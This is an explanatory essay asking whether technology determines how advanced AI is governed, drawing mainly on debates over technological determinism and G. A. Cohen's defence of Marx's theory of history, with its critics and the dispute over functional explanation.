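# Does technology determine how advanced AI is governed?

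## What would it mean for technology to decide how AI is governed?

Technological determinism is a family of views about how far technology follows its own course and how strongly it shapes the society that uses it. Its best-known line comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. According to *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), that remark launched the modern debate.

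For advanced AI, the debate is about whether the technology determines who controls it. Suppose history were rerun several times from 1950, and engineers arrived at the same AI systems each time. In our history, private companies train most of the strongest models and governments write rules around them. In a rerun, an army, a state telephone monopoly or a United Nations agency might own the models instead. A determinist expects similar kinds of bodies to end up in charge each time, while an opponent expects the outcome to vary widely.

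Technology here means tools and the knowledge of how to make and use them. For AI, that covers the trained models, the specialised chips that run them, the data and the engineering know-how. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that people expect one another to follow, such as a court, a joint-stock company or a patent system. Governance is all the arrangements by which people direct AI: who owns it, what rules a company sets for itself, what the law requires and what treaties forbid.

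Keeping these separate matters because some writers have defined "technology" much more broadly. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul used it to mean a whole way of relating to reality, with efficiency as its chief value. If the word already includes the efficient organisation of people, then "technology shapes institutions" is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

### Two claims that usually travel together

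In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three traditions, the first of which includes Ellul and Martin Heidegger. He finds two assumptions in this tradition. The first is that technology develops by its own laws and is hardly open to human choice, and the second is that its effect on society is deterministic. We can call the first the autonomy claim and the second, which covers technology's effect on institutions, the shaping claim.

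Either claim can be true without the other. Even if researchers would have reached today's AI models by about the same year under any government, that would not determine who owns them. One country could nationalise its laboratories while another left them owned by shareholders. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction, arguing that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability is not what curtails human agency.

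Nuclear weapons illustrate the opposite combination. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the atomic bomb, by its nature, requires an authoritarian political structure to control its risks. A government can decide not to build a bomb, but if Winner is right, a government that builds one must also adopt an authoritarian chain of command to control it.

Which claim is true affects how people can influence AI. If only the autonomy claim holds, campaigning to halt development is futile, but campaigning over ownership may succeed. If only the shaping claim holds, deciding to build a system largely decides how it will be governed, so people who wait until the rules are being written to make their arguments are too late.

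### How strong a claim?

Both claims have hard and soft versions. A hard determinist holds that technology alone fixes a single outcome, however else societies differ. A soft determinist holds that technology makes some outcomes much more likely or much easier to achieve than others, but that politics, law and chance also matter. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum, and few serious writers hold either extreme.

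*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described "technodeterminist", makes the soft shaping claim that an observer can substantially predict the nature of a society from its mode of economic production. The word "substantially" makes the claim soft, and so easier to believe, but also harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any counterexample to other causes.

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) recommended applying the term "technological determinism" to any view that gives more weight than its rivals to technology's autonomy or to its power over society. Dafoe, who worked on the subject as a political scientist before joining Google DeepMind, later described several strands of it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

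- Technological politics is the idea that people build their aims into objects, which then go on constraining others. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- Technological momentum comes from sunk costs. A city that has spread out to suit cars cannot easily acquire a dense, walkable centre afterwards.
- Unintended consequences were a worry of Winner's. Each invention has effects that nobody foresaw, and society gets buffeted from one to the next.
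- Competition is the strand that Dafoe developed into a theory, in which military and economic rivalry pushes societies towards whatever arrangements make them stronger.

These differ a good deal in how much they leave to human choice. Somebody chose to build the boulevards. Momentum leaves wide choice early and little later, so what one generation chose freely can look inevitable to the next. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) applies this to AI through the idea of lock-in, in which a limited set of actors forces later generations onto a technological path. The drift that worried Winner is arguably not determinism, because although nobody controls it, it would probably end somewhere else if history were rerun.

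The main rival to the shaping claim is the contingency view, which holds that the same technology is compatible with several lasting institutional outcomes, and that politics, early decisions or chance determine which one occurs. *Explaining large historical change* (2020) points out that coincidence and unexpected actions make historical outcomes contingent, while ordinary causal mechanisms remain at work and can be studied. A contingency theorist can accept that compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) is expensive and that this favours large organisations, but still deny that it determines whether the large organisation is a company or a ministry.

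Social constructivism has a narrower subject, the design and use of the technology itself. In Wiebe Bijker's model, social groups interpret the same artefact differently, each interpretation suggests its own line of further development, and the path depends on which interpretation becomes dominant. Van de Poel points out that the model gives no independent role to what engineers know at a given time or to what is technically feasible. This is a gap for a field like AI, where the cost of hardware limits what anyone can try. Someone can also be a constructivist about design and a determinist about everything after it, holding that groups fight over what to build and that the winning technology then determines institutions.

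Van de Poel prefers a third position, co-evolution, in which neither technology nor society fully determines the other and some aspects of technology become very hard to change. This view is sensible, but stated this generally, it fits almost any history. It needs to be more specific before anyone can use it to work out what to expect from AI.

### Determinism and fatalism

People often take determinism to mean that they should resign themselves to what happens. Philosophers use "fatalism" more precisely, for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fatalism*). The ancient Greeks called the inference from "this will happen" to "nothing I do matters" the Idle Argument. The argument goes that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. If you are fated not to recover,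 the doctor cannot help, so there is no point in going either way. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the conclusion does not follow, because you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor.

The same reply applies to AI governance. Even if it were certain that governments will one day license large AI models, the reason might be that officials will draft the bill and legislators will vote for it. In that case, an official would be wrong to treat the certainty of licensing as a reason not to work on it.

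G. A. Cohen, the Oxford philosopher who developed the shaping claim most fully in defending Marx's theory of history, made the same move. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) highlights a footnote in which Cohen says that, to the extent that historical outcomes are inevitable, they are inevitable because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of what they do. The socialist website Left Voice quotes the same sentence and calls Cohen's position fatalist. That seems mistaken, since Cohen is saying that human action causes the outcome.

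This offers only limited comfort. Chrysippus's patient can change the result by going to the doctor, but in a contest among many laboratories or states, the result may depend on what the participants do collectively and hardly at all on what any one of them does. A laboratory that declines to build a system may only give its place to a competitor. This is still not fatalism, because the competitor's action brings about the result, but the difference can be hard to feel from inside the laboratory. So when someone claims that an outcome is inevitable, it helps to ask who would have to act differently to prevent it, and how many of them.

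### Four questions inside one

"How AI gets governed" bundles together at least four questions, and a person can be a determinist about one and not about the next.

1. Does anyone build advanced AI at all?
2. What kind do they build? It might assist a worker or replace one. Its developer might keep it on private servers or release it as an open-weight model, with the trained parameters published for anyone who has the hardware to run it.
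3. Who controls it: companies, armies, civil ministries, or millions of separate users?
4. Which rules bind those who build and use it?

The autonomy claim is about whether people build AI and what kind they build, and the shaping claim is about control and rules. Disputes about AI's future often concern only one of these issues. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that agents which fully substitute for human labour "will inevitably be created", and that the choice between such agents and tools that only assist people is a false one. Luke Drago disputes this in *Technocalvinism*, rejecting total determinism and arguing that people can change which technologies get developed ahead of others. Both positions concern the kind of AI people build, so a legislator could not infer from either one alone whether to expect public or private ownership.

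The answers constrain each other. Once copies of an open-weight model have spread, no single body can recall them, so a decision about the kind of AI partly settles the question of control. Rules can also determine whether certain systems are built at all, as a treaty banning their training would if states enforced it. A determinist who treats the four questions as a simple sequence, with rules coming last, therefore needs to argue for that order.

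### What scholars have concluded, and from what distance

Determinism has a poor reputation in science and technology studies, the academic field closest to the subject. Dafoe surveyed 60 references from the field, taking the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals: *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*. Dafoe's article describes "technological determinism" as mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim.

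The attitude has not softened since. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write that the field and its neighbours have "conclusively rejected" determinism and complain that the belief persists everywhere else. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026) similarly complains that virtually every influential figure in American public life who speaks about AI presents it as in some basic way out of control.

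The field's verdict should change a reader's mind only slightly, because the sample is small and the search favours critics. The search used a phrase that scholars mostly use as an accusation, so it missed people who hold determinist views under other names, as many economic historians do. The survey is weak evidence about whether technology shapes institutions, though it is good evidence of how one field talks.

 

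In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed a decade of writing on technology across several disciplines. At opposite extremes were business historians, who stressed technology's role in producing the modern firm, and labour historians, who described workers rejecting the machines that managers brought in or limiting their effects. Misa mainly argued that the scale of analysis explained much of the disagreement. Writers who took a macro perspective gave technology a causal role in history, while those who wrote micro studies did not.

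Dafoe takes the same view and offers an analogy. Some scientists study waves by watching the wind, and others by throwing rocks into the water. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The scientists would be wrong to dismiss the report merely because nobody can yet explain how the moon pulls water. Likewise, long-run patterns in history may be real even if no one involved at the time could see them.

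The analogy shows only that such patterns could exist. A broad enough description can also make it look as if there is a pattern. For example, "every industrial state regulates dangerous products" is true, but it leaves out nearly everything people fight about, such as which agency regulates, which products it covers and who pays. A close-up study has the opposite fault, because it records the arguments in one ministry but can miss that every ministry in the world was under the same pressure. Both kinds of account may be right about the outcomes they describe. Technology might determine that states take some control of powerful AI while leaving the form of that control wide open.

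AI governance has a short history, so almost all the evidence about it comes from looking at individual decisions and events up close, and that kind of evidence tends to show people making choices. The last few years are therefore weaker evidence that politics decides everything than they may seem.

### Tests

Nobody can rerun history, so we have to rely on comparisons. The most direct comparison is between societies with the same technology and different institutions. Suppose two countries run equally capable AI systems, but one keeps them in a ministry and the other leaves them to listed companies. If that difference lasts, it counts heavily against the shaping claim. It has to last because determinists who rely on competition expect convergence only after the weaker arrangement has had time to lose. A critic can fairly ask them to say in advance how long that should take.

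The reverse comparison is between places with different technology but the same institutions. If a country with no AI industry passes nearly the same statute as a country with several leading laboratories, imitation, trade pressure or a shared legal tradition is a more likely cause than the technology.

An institution that existed before a technology cannot be its product in any simple sense. The business corporation is centuries older than the computer, and corporate law may explain private control of AI better than any property of neural networks does. But on Cohen's theory, an arrangement can arise because it would help production to grow, in which case the productive forces explain the arrangement even though it came first.

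The last test is whether a claim rules out any outcome. "AI will transform government" fits every future in which government changes. "No state will leave militarily decisive AI in purely private hands for more than ten years" is worth arguing about because it could turn out false. Contingency theorists need to be just as precise. If they respond to every regularity by saying "it could have gone otherwise", they should be able to name the other outcome and explain what would have made it last.

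## Does productive power grow through history, and do institutions follow it?

The line about the hand-mill comes from Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*, an 1847 polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. It sounds less mechanical in context, where Marx argues that people make their social relations just as they make cloth and linen, and remake them when they find new ways of earning a living. A few lines later he adds that there is "a continual movement of growth in productive forces".

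Marx built these ideas into a theory of history in 1859, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He argued that people enter into relations of production that suit the stage their productive forces have reached. Those relations form the economic structure of society, and a legal and political superstructure rises on it. As the productive forces grow, they come into conflict with the relations of production, which had helped them develop but now become "fetters" on them. An era of social revolution then begins.

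Marx sets all this out in about a page. Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, complains that Marx mostly leaves the Preface's key terms undefined or defines them by one another. G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978) defined the terms and, more unusually, argued for the theory. Roberts, in *Analytical Marxism*, calls Cohen's book arguably the most accomplished defence of technological determinism ever produced.

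### What counts as what in a steam-mill

Productive forces are what people use to produce things: tools, machines, materials and premises, and also the strength, skill and technical knowledge of the people who work. Relations of production are relations of effective power over those forces, including power over other people's labour. The superstructure consists of legal and political institutions. Cohen's categories sort a steam-mill like this:

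| In or around the mill | Category |
|---|---|
| The engine, the millstones, the grain, the building | Productive forces |
| The miller's skill and the engineer's knowledge of steam | Productive forces |
| The owner's actual power to decide who uses the mill | Relations of production |
| The worker's power to leave for another employer | Relations of production |
| The law of property, and the courts and police who enforce it | Superstructure |
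| The songs people sing at work | None of these |

By the same definitions, a trained AI model is a productive force, and a company's control over it is a relation of production.

An owner's power over property is hardest to distinguish from legal title to it. If a gang seizes a mill, it gains power over the mill while the evicted owner keeps the title. But in a law-abiding society, owners have power because they have title, so law seems to explain the economy. Cohen, in *Forças produtivas e relações de produção* (2010), the Portuguese translation of a 1983 essay, accepts that law gives owners this power. He nevertheless explains law by its effects, arguing that it has the content it does because that content keeps a particular economic structure in place.

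The same essay classifies producers by what they control. A slave has no power over their own labour or the means of production, and a serf has some power over each. A proletarian has full power over their own labour and none over the means of production, while an independent producer has full power over both. Slaves, proletarians or a family of independent producers could all operate the same mill, at least for a while, so Cohen needs an argument that the mill favours one of these arrangements.

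Cohen measures productive power by how little labour the producers must spend to meet their own unavoidable physical needs. Suppose a village needs 280 working days per person each year to feed, clothe and house itself, and a new mill cuts that to 250. Its productive power has grown, even if the villagers spend the extra 30 days grinding flour for a lord. Those spare days are the surplus, and much of the theory depends on its size.

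### Why productive power should grow

The development thesis holds that productive forces tend to grow throughout history. Cohen derives it from three premises about human beings and their situation.

1. Scarcity: people cannot satisfy most of their wants without effort.
2. Rationality: people who know how to satisfy a pressing want are disposed to use the means of doing so.
3. Intelligence: people are clever enough to find ways of improving their situation.

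When someone discovers how to get the same flour with less work, people will therefore tend to adopt the method and will not willingly go back. Cohen deliberately keeps his premises free of reference to any particular kind of society. If growth in the productive forces depended on having the right institutions, institutions would explain that growth, whereas Cohen wants the growth to explain the institutions.

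Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, doubt that scarcity is independent of social arrangements. A hut may be adequate shelter until someone builds a palace next to it, and whether the palace gets built depends partly on who controls the surplus. They also point out that medieval society at times had nearly as many holy days as working days, so if we measure scarcity by leisure, the Middle Ages had more surplus time than modern capitalism. Cohen's measure of productive power partly answers this, since it counts only physical needs, not needs that a society has taught people to have. But scarcity also has to explain why people work to relieve it. They respond to the shortages they feel, and the hut's owner may start to feel short of space only when the palace goes up.

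The same critics grant that people are rational but ask who has the power to act on their reasons. Feudal lords fought one another for territory, which required revenue, armed followers and equipment. So they had reason to extract more from their peasants and to encourage better means of waging war, which created pressure to improve farming. Peasants would probably have preferred living without a lord, even with no technical progress, to living under one with slow progress. That preference was rational, but they lacked the power to act on it.

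If this is right, feudal relations of production caused the growth that was supposed to explain such relations. This is a bigger problem for Cohen's derivation than for the thesis itself. Productive power could still tend to grow because some group in most societies has a reason to promote it. One obvious candidate for such a reason is rivalry between armed powers, the starting point of Dafoe's theory. But the growth would then have a social cause, and a defender of the thesis would have to show that this cause operates widely enough to produce a trend across history.

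Joshua Cohen, a different philosopher with the same surname, objected in a 1982 review of the book that each person may want less toil without their society becoming more productive. Suppose twenty households could dig a channel to power a mill. Each would have to dig for ten days, and the mill would save every household fifteen days of grinding by hand, including any that had not helped. If the others are going to dig anyway, a household that stays at home gains fifteen days instead of five. If every household reasons this way, nobody digs and the mill is never built, even though all twenty households are rational, intelligent and short of time.

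G. A. Cohen and Will Kymlicka replied in 1988 that the material environment may force people to deal with each other repeatedly, and that rational people can then learn to cooperate where production requires it. If the channel needs repairs every spring, for example, a household that shirks this year can expect no help next year. Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, concedes that the reply showed he had overstated his criticism. But he points out that the reply relies on a fact about the environment beyond scarcity, since scarcity alone does not put people in situations where cooperation is the only stable outcome, or even more likely than conflict.

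Joshua Cohen seems to be right that scarcity, rationality and intelligence give individuals a reason to want more productive power but do not ensure that a society gets it. Anyone who claims that productive power grows through history therefore needs historical evidence that something has regularly stopped people from maintaining societies that block growth, and a reason to expect this to continue.

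Some historical cases are hard to reconcile with the thesis. Levine and Wright cite classical China. On the traditional Marxist account, its centralised state absorbed the merchants into the ruling class, and its towns had no independence. The peasants may have wanted the officials gone, but they lived in scattered communities and could not act together. Production could have grown further under other arrangements, but no group inside the society could introduce them. Levine and Wright acknowledge that their point depends on this account being accurate. When the Roman Empire declined, productive power fell rather than stagnated. Cohen responds to this case by saying that the thesis describes a tendency, which extraordinary circumstances can override.

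Cohen can legitimately call the growth of productive power a tendency. Children tend to grow, and an illness that stunts one child does not refute this. However, we know roughly how often children fail to grow, and Cohen offers no comparable figure for societies, so it is unclear how many centuries of stagnation, in how large a share of the world, would count against him. Tomlinson, in *Review of G. A. Cohen, Karl Marx's Theory of History*, also quotes the phrase "regression is forbidden" from the book, which is much stronger than a tendency.

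Competition in a capitalist market weeds out inefficient methods, because firms that keep using them lose customers and eventually fail. Wood's *Marxism and the Course of History* argues that no such process operated in the older Asian economies or in Soviet-style planned ones. A process found only within capitalism cannot explain how capitalism replaced other systems.

### From growth to institutions

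The primacy thesis is the further claim that the level of productive power explains the relations of production. Cohen's argument for it starts from the idea that a given level is compatible with only some relations. For example, he argues that slavery could not be the general condition of producers in a society that relies on computer technology, because workers educated enough to run the technology would revolt successfully.

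Cohen saw that this constraint is not enough, because it runs both ways. If slavery is incompatible with advanced technology, a slave society might keep slavery and stay backward. But if the productive forces keep growing, as the development thesis holds, they will eventually stop fitting the relations of production, and one or the other will have to change. Cohen argues that people will change the relations rather than give up productive power they already have, because under scarcity it would be irrational to accept that loss.

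Jacobin reproduces a story that Cohen used to illustrate how class relations can arise because they allow production to grow. In a poor village of equals, someone suggests installing treadmills on the riverbank to irrigate the fields. Everyone approves, but nobody wants to tread, so the villagers choose treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders need supervisors, and plenty of people volunteer for that job. The village gradually divides into classes of treaders, farmers and supervisors.

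The story makes the step look easier than it is. The villagers put the idea to a meeting, see the benefits correctly and act together. Joshua Cohen doubts that rational individuals will always manage this. Levine and Wright similarly worry that a class may have an interest in new relations of production but lack the organisation to bring them about.

Applied to history at large, the argument yields four broad stages, which Cohen matches to the size of the surplus.

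- With no surplus there are no classes, because there is nothing for a ruling class to live on.
- A small surplus goes with class societies such as those based on slavery or serfdom. Producers would not choose the sacrifices needed to enlarge it, so growth requires a class that takes the surplus from them.
- A moderately high surplus goes with capitalism, in which market competition compels owners to keep investing.
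- A massive surplus makes a classless society possible, since nobody has to impose further toil on anyone.

Cohen later tightened the logic in response to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. The primacy thesis requires both that the level of productive power determines which relations would promote further growth, and that those relations prevail because they would promote it. If only the second claim were true, a society's dominant ideology might determine which relations would promote growth. Believers might work hard for priests and badly for merchants, for instance. The relations that promoted growth would still prevail, but ideology, rather than the level of productive power, would explain which relations those were.

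The argument also works only if the relations of production that prevail are the best available for growth. If several would do, the level of the productive forces does not explain why a society has one and not another. Levine and Wright think this is why Cohen insists on the point even for pre-capitalist societies, where it looks implausible because most of their arrangements did little to encourage growth. Cohen responds that relations can be the best available for growth at the time without causing it.

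In one important case, G. A. Cohen concedes that there is no plausible argument that the level of technology required serfdom in one place and slavery in another. Joshua Cohen applies this to the late Roman Empire, where a form of serfdom replaced slavery on the land. If both suited production equally well, Christianity or Stoic philosophy could have brought about the change without contradicting the theory, yet the change mattered a great deal to the people who lived through it.

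The rise of capitalism is a more damaging case, because G. A. Cohen did claim that the productive forces required capitalism specifically. Marx's late letters about Russia point the other way. As Joshua Cohen reconstructs Marx's reasoning, farming had reached a point where further growth required larger units. Small peasant proprietors in England held their land separately, so the only realistic way to create larger units was for them to lose the land and then work together for wages. Russian peasants held land in common, so they could in principle have pooled their labour without passing through capitalism.

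Marx may have been wrong about Russia. Eighteen years later Lenin argued that capitalism was already spreading there, and that the peasants of the commune were its "deepest and most durable foundation". But Marx's reasoning does not depend on this example. Technology may have required larger-scale production while the older pattern of landholding determined whether capitalists, the state or cooperatives would organise it, as the contingency view predicts.

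Cohen later developed reservations about the theory and narrowed it. In essays from the 1980s, which he added to the 2000 edition, he argued that Marxists had neglected people's need for an identity, which religion and nationality help to meet. He therefore proposed a "restricted" historical materialism, which explains non-economic institutions only where they matter to the economy. A religion might develop for non-economic reasons, as long as it did not hinder productive growth.

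This makes the theory easier to defend, but it also explains much less. Joshua Cohen considers an even more modest version, which would explain changes in the relations of production only where they affect productive growth. He observes that this version could be true and still not explain an extension of political rights, or even the end of slavery, wherever production would have grown just as well without the change. Much of what people want to know about an institution is how free it leaves them, and production may grow equally well under institutions that differ widely in this respect.

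### When do institutions hold production back?

The whole theory depends on fettering, the condition in which relations of production hold back the productive forces and so become due for replacement. Fettering can mean either that the relations slow the growth of productive power or that they lead people to use the power they already have wastefully.

A guild rule that forbids large workshops fetters the growth of productive power, because it keeps out a more efficient method. Cohen's main charge against modern capitalism is about how productive power is used. Capitalism, he writes, brings society "to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". Suppose a new engine doubles the flour a mill produces per hour. The workers could go home at midday with output unchanged, or work the same hours and make twice as much. Cohen argues that capitalist firms are biased towards more output because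 they produce in order to sell, and that the extra output then requires people to want more goods.

Cohen had good reason to count wasteful use of productive power as fettering. Capitalism develops technology faster than any earlier system has, so if fettering only meant slow growth, the theory would give little reason to expect capitalism to end. But defining fettering by use weakens the prediction that it will end. Workers can see shortages and falling incomes when relations of production choke off growth, but Levine and Wright doubt that workers will blame capitalism, or think a revolution worth its risks, when those relations turn every improvement into more goods instead of more free time.

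Cohen preferred a relative definition of fettering, in which existing relations fetter the productive forces when some alternative would do better. He rejected defining it as complete stagnation, a point that even a rigid class society may never reach. His final version combines the growth of the forces with their use, so relations are fetters whenever output over time stays below what other relations would have made possible.

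Joshua Cohen finds this definition too vague to yield firm predictions. He suggests that "output" might have to mean something like the standard of living, but people can disagree about whether more work for more pay raises it, and about whether to judge a society by the total, the average or the position of its worst-off members. If any reasonable standard will do, the theory would fit whatever happened, because nearly every surviving institution is best by one standard and nearly every fallen one was deficient by another.

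The theory also sets no limit on how long institutions can lag behind productive power. Cohen accepts that outdated relations can persist for a while, because the class that benefits from them still has the power to defend them. That is obviously true, but without a limit, an institution that holds back production for fifty years does not refute the theory.

### The Soviet Union as a test

The Preface says that superior relations of production never replace older ones before the material conditions for the new ones have matured. Russia in 1917 was poor and largely agricultural, so on this view it was not ready for socialism. Cohen concluded in 1978 that premature attempts at revolution, whatever their immediate outcome, "will eventuate in a restoration of capitalist society" (quoted in Levine and Wright).

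Thirteen years later the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Jacobin's *The Tragic Failure of the Soviet Experiment Doesn't Mean We Should Reject Socialism* (2023), Cohen's essay "The Future of a Disillusion" appeared in the last issue of *New Left Review* before the dissolution, when his forecast of collapse was almost redundant. The earlier sentence is better evidence because he wrote it when few people expected the Soviet system to fall. In *Marxism after the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, Cohen (1999) argued that the failure broadly confirmed the theory, which would have been hard to sustain if the revolution had succeeded in building socialism.

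This reading could clearly have failed in one respect, and few grand theories of history are so exposed to refutation. According to Jacobin's account of Cohen, the theory would have been false if Stalin had been right that a flourishing society beyond capitalism could grow in a country that was still half-feudal in 1917. A prosperous, stable and recognisably socialist Soviet Union would have counted heavily against the theory, and no redefinition of fettering would have hidden that.

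The prediction had no deadline, though. "Whatever their immediate outcome" allows a premature revolution to survive for an unspecified time, and this one lasted 74 years. Had the Soviet Union still existed in 2010, Cohen could have said that the restoration was still coming. The word "superior" is also vague. If the Soviet system had lasted but remained poor and repressive, a defender of the prediction could have said that Soviet relations of production were never superior, so the Preface had never ruled them out.

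A more serious problem is that other theories predicted the same result. Many economists held that central planning could not work well anywhere, because planners lack the information that market prices carry. On their view, Soviet socialism would have failed however advanced Russia had been in 1917. Testing this explanation against Cohen's would require a socialist economy that began with high productive power. East Germany and the Czech lands come closest, since both were industrial before communist rule, and their systems collapsed too. But the Soviet Union had imposed and propped up their governments, so they are a poor test of what an advanced country would have built for itself.

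Soviet industrialisation raises a separate difficulty. Cohen had argued that only capitalism could impose the sacrifices needed to raise productive power from a moderate to a high level. Levine and Wright objected in 1980 that he never directly confronted the possibility of a class society that builds up industry under orders instead of for profit. The Soviet Union became an industrial power in roughly that way, and caused terrible suffering in doing so. Its later stagnation and fall fit Cohen's view that such an arrangement cannot last, but for several decades people used broadly the same industrial technology under two very different sets of relations of production.

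## Can an institution be explained by what it does for production?

Institutions affect production. A patent law can encourage invention, and a competitive market pushes firms to buy better machines. Cohen accepts that relations of production control how the productive forces develop, and that law and the state hold those relations in place. Yet his primacy thesis is that the productive forces explain the relations of production. If institutions have so much influence over technology, it is hard to see how technology can explain them.

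Cohen's answer relies on functional explanation, which explains a thing by its tendency to have a certain effect. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier. Likewise, capitalist ownership might exist because it speeds up the growth of productive forces. On this reading, the influence of institutions on production doesn't contradict the theory, because the explanation depends on that influence.

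Cohen sets this out in two essays in *Analytical Marxism* (1986), a collection edited by the economist John Roemer. Cohen says he knows no other way to make Marx's claims consistent. That is a good reason to read Marx this way, but no reason to think the explanations are true.

### What does the explaining

Suppose an arrangement E brings about a benefit F. According to Cohen, E occurred because it *would* cause F. Before E occurred, the situation was already such that an event like E would produce an event like F. We cannot say that E occurred because F occurred, or because E caused F, since both happened only after E occurred.

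A general statement of this kind is called a consequence law:

> If E would bring about F, then E occurs.

Under an ordinary causal law, if C happens, E happens. In a consequence law, a fact about what would happen takes the place of C. Such a fact is a disposition, like the fragility of a window pane, which exists before anyone throws a stone.

Cohen's main example is an industry in which small workshops give way to large factories. In a hypothetical town in 1850, shoemakers work in groups of ten and a pair of shoes costs ten shillings to make. Stitching machines have just become available, and a steam engine that drives forty of them costs little more than one that drives four. A factory with 200 workers could therefore make a pair for six shillings. Nobody has built such a factory yet, but it is already true that large scale would cut costs.

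By 1870 most of the town's shoes come from factories. Its engravers still work in small shops, because their work costs the same per piece at any scale. If firms in many industries grow where size would cut costs and stay small where it would not, we have good evidence that the shoe firms grew because size would cut their costs.

The savings a factory makes in 1870 cannot explain why someone built it in 1860. An owner who built it to exploit economies of scale would have had the same reason for building it even if it had burned down the night before it opened and never saved any money.

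The new machines and engine correspond to the existing level of the productive forces in Cohen's theory, and the factory corresponds to the relations of production. The explanation is not circular, because the level of technology that explains the institution comes before the growth that the institution produces.

### Useful by accident

An institution can be useful even if its usefulness does not explain why it exists. Cohen imagines ten communities, each close to falling apart because it lacks a religion. A prophet visits all ten. Only one converts, because its members like the prophet's looks, and it survives while the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need does not explain why it has one.

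Cohen thinks many Marxists miss this distinction. They say that the state serves capitalism, and when someone points to welfare payments or trade-union rights, they find some indirect way in which these serve capitalism too. Few say what a state would have to do to count against the claim. When they do show that a policy is useful to capitalism, they often treat that as an explanation of why the policy exists.

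The political scientist Jon Elster went further and argued that Marxists should largely give up functional explanation. His article, Cohen's reply and four other contributions took up most of the July 1982 issue of Theory and Society.

One of Elster's examples is a letter in which Marx discusses the hostility of English workers towards Irish ones. The hostility divided the workers and so helped their employers, and Marx says that the ruling classes kept it alive through the press and the pulpit. Elster thinks it more likely that English workers found someone to look down on, which eased their frustration at being dominated. On this account, employers benefited from the hostility and may have inflamed it, but did not create it.

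A consequence law can also hold without explaining the institution, because one cause may produce both the institution and its usefulness. Elster adapts a case from the historian Paul Veyne about the poor in the ancient world who accepted their rulers. Severe inequality led people to resign themselves to their position. It also made their resignation useful to the rulers, who would otherwise have had to hold them down by force. Under milder inequality, people neither resigned themselves nor rebelled, so the rulers had nothing to gain from resignation. So resignation occurred whenever it would have been useful to the rulers, but inequality caused it, and its usefulness played no part.

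Even a true law may fail to explain a particular case. Suppose the rulers would have indoctrinated any population that became restless. Then there is a real connection between how useful resignation is and whether it occurs. But if a population had already resigned itself, the rulers never had to act, and something else explains its resignation.

Ordinary causal explanations face both difficulties. We deal with them by tracing the steps between cause and effect, and Elster wants functional explanations to meet the same standard. He later conceded that Cohen's account is hard to fault in principle, and objected mainly on practical grounds. For example, we would need to know when capitalism became the best arrangement for growth and when it will stop being the best, and it is unclear how anyone could find out.

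### Game theory as a replacement

Elster proposed that Marxists instead use game theory, the study of choices in which each participant's best move depends on what the others do. A game-theoretic explanation starts from the aims and options of the people or organisations involved, so it cannot rest merely on the claim that capitalism needed the outcome.

A functionalist might say that workers in a capitalist democracy tolerate high profits because the system needs profits to grow. Elster, drawing on work by Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein, instead describes a game between organised workers, organised employers and the state. Workers can influence how much of the product goes to profit, and employers decide how much of that profit to invest. Workers will accept profits if they expect investment to raise their consumption later, and employers will invest if they expect to keep enough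 of the returns. The state can alter both expectations by taxing profits and giving tax relief on investment. A compromise may last because each side expects to do worse by breaking it.

This account identifies who acts and what would make them act differently, but it is incomplete. Elster admits that the full game is probably too complex to solve, and he does not think game theory works everywhere. When wages rise, for instance, each firm might want to search for labour-saving inventions only if other firms do not. That game has no stable solution, so Elster turns to ordinary causes, such as managers paying more attention to whichever cost has just gone up.

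Cohen agreed that game theory could help explain strikes, alliances and revolutions, but denied that it could replace the core of Marx's theory. On his view, it may explain why a class wins a particular struggle, while the needs of production explain which class prevails in the long run. A Marxist would still have to show that production has this long-run power, which Cohen's reply does not do.

The game-theoretic alternative has its own weaknesses. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) points out that Elster himself acknowledged in 1982 that game theory had produced few testable hypotheses, and argues that game-theoretic models of large social changes remain as detached from evidence as the theories they were supposed to replace. It also criticises Cohen for identifying a motive to adopt more productive institutions without showing that people acted on it. Both criticisms seem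 fair about the rise of capitalism, but the criticism of Cohen is less damaging if we can justify an explanation before we know how it works.

### Explaining without a mechanism

Cohen argues that we can explain an institution by what it does for production even if we don't know the mechanism. Someone who knows nothing about oxygen can be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. If someone who knows no genetics sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides, they can reasonably conclude that resistance spreads because it protects the insects. People had evidence for such explanations before Darwin's theory showed how they work.

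This seems right in general, but it gives the primacy thesis little support. We have seen thousands of matches struck and many insects become resistant to pesticide, and we can compare these cases with unstruck matches and unsprayed fields. As Elster notes, the rise of capitalism looks like the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. With so few comparisons, a defender of the thesis needs to know the mechanism much more than a biologist does. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's reliance on laws.

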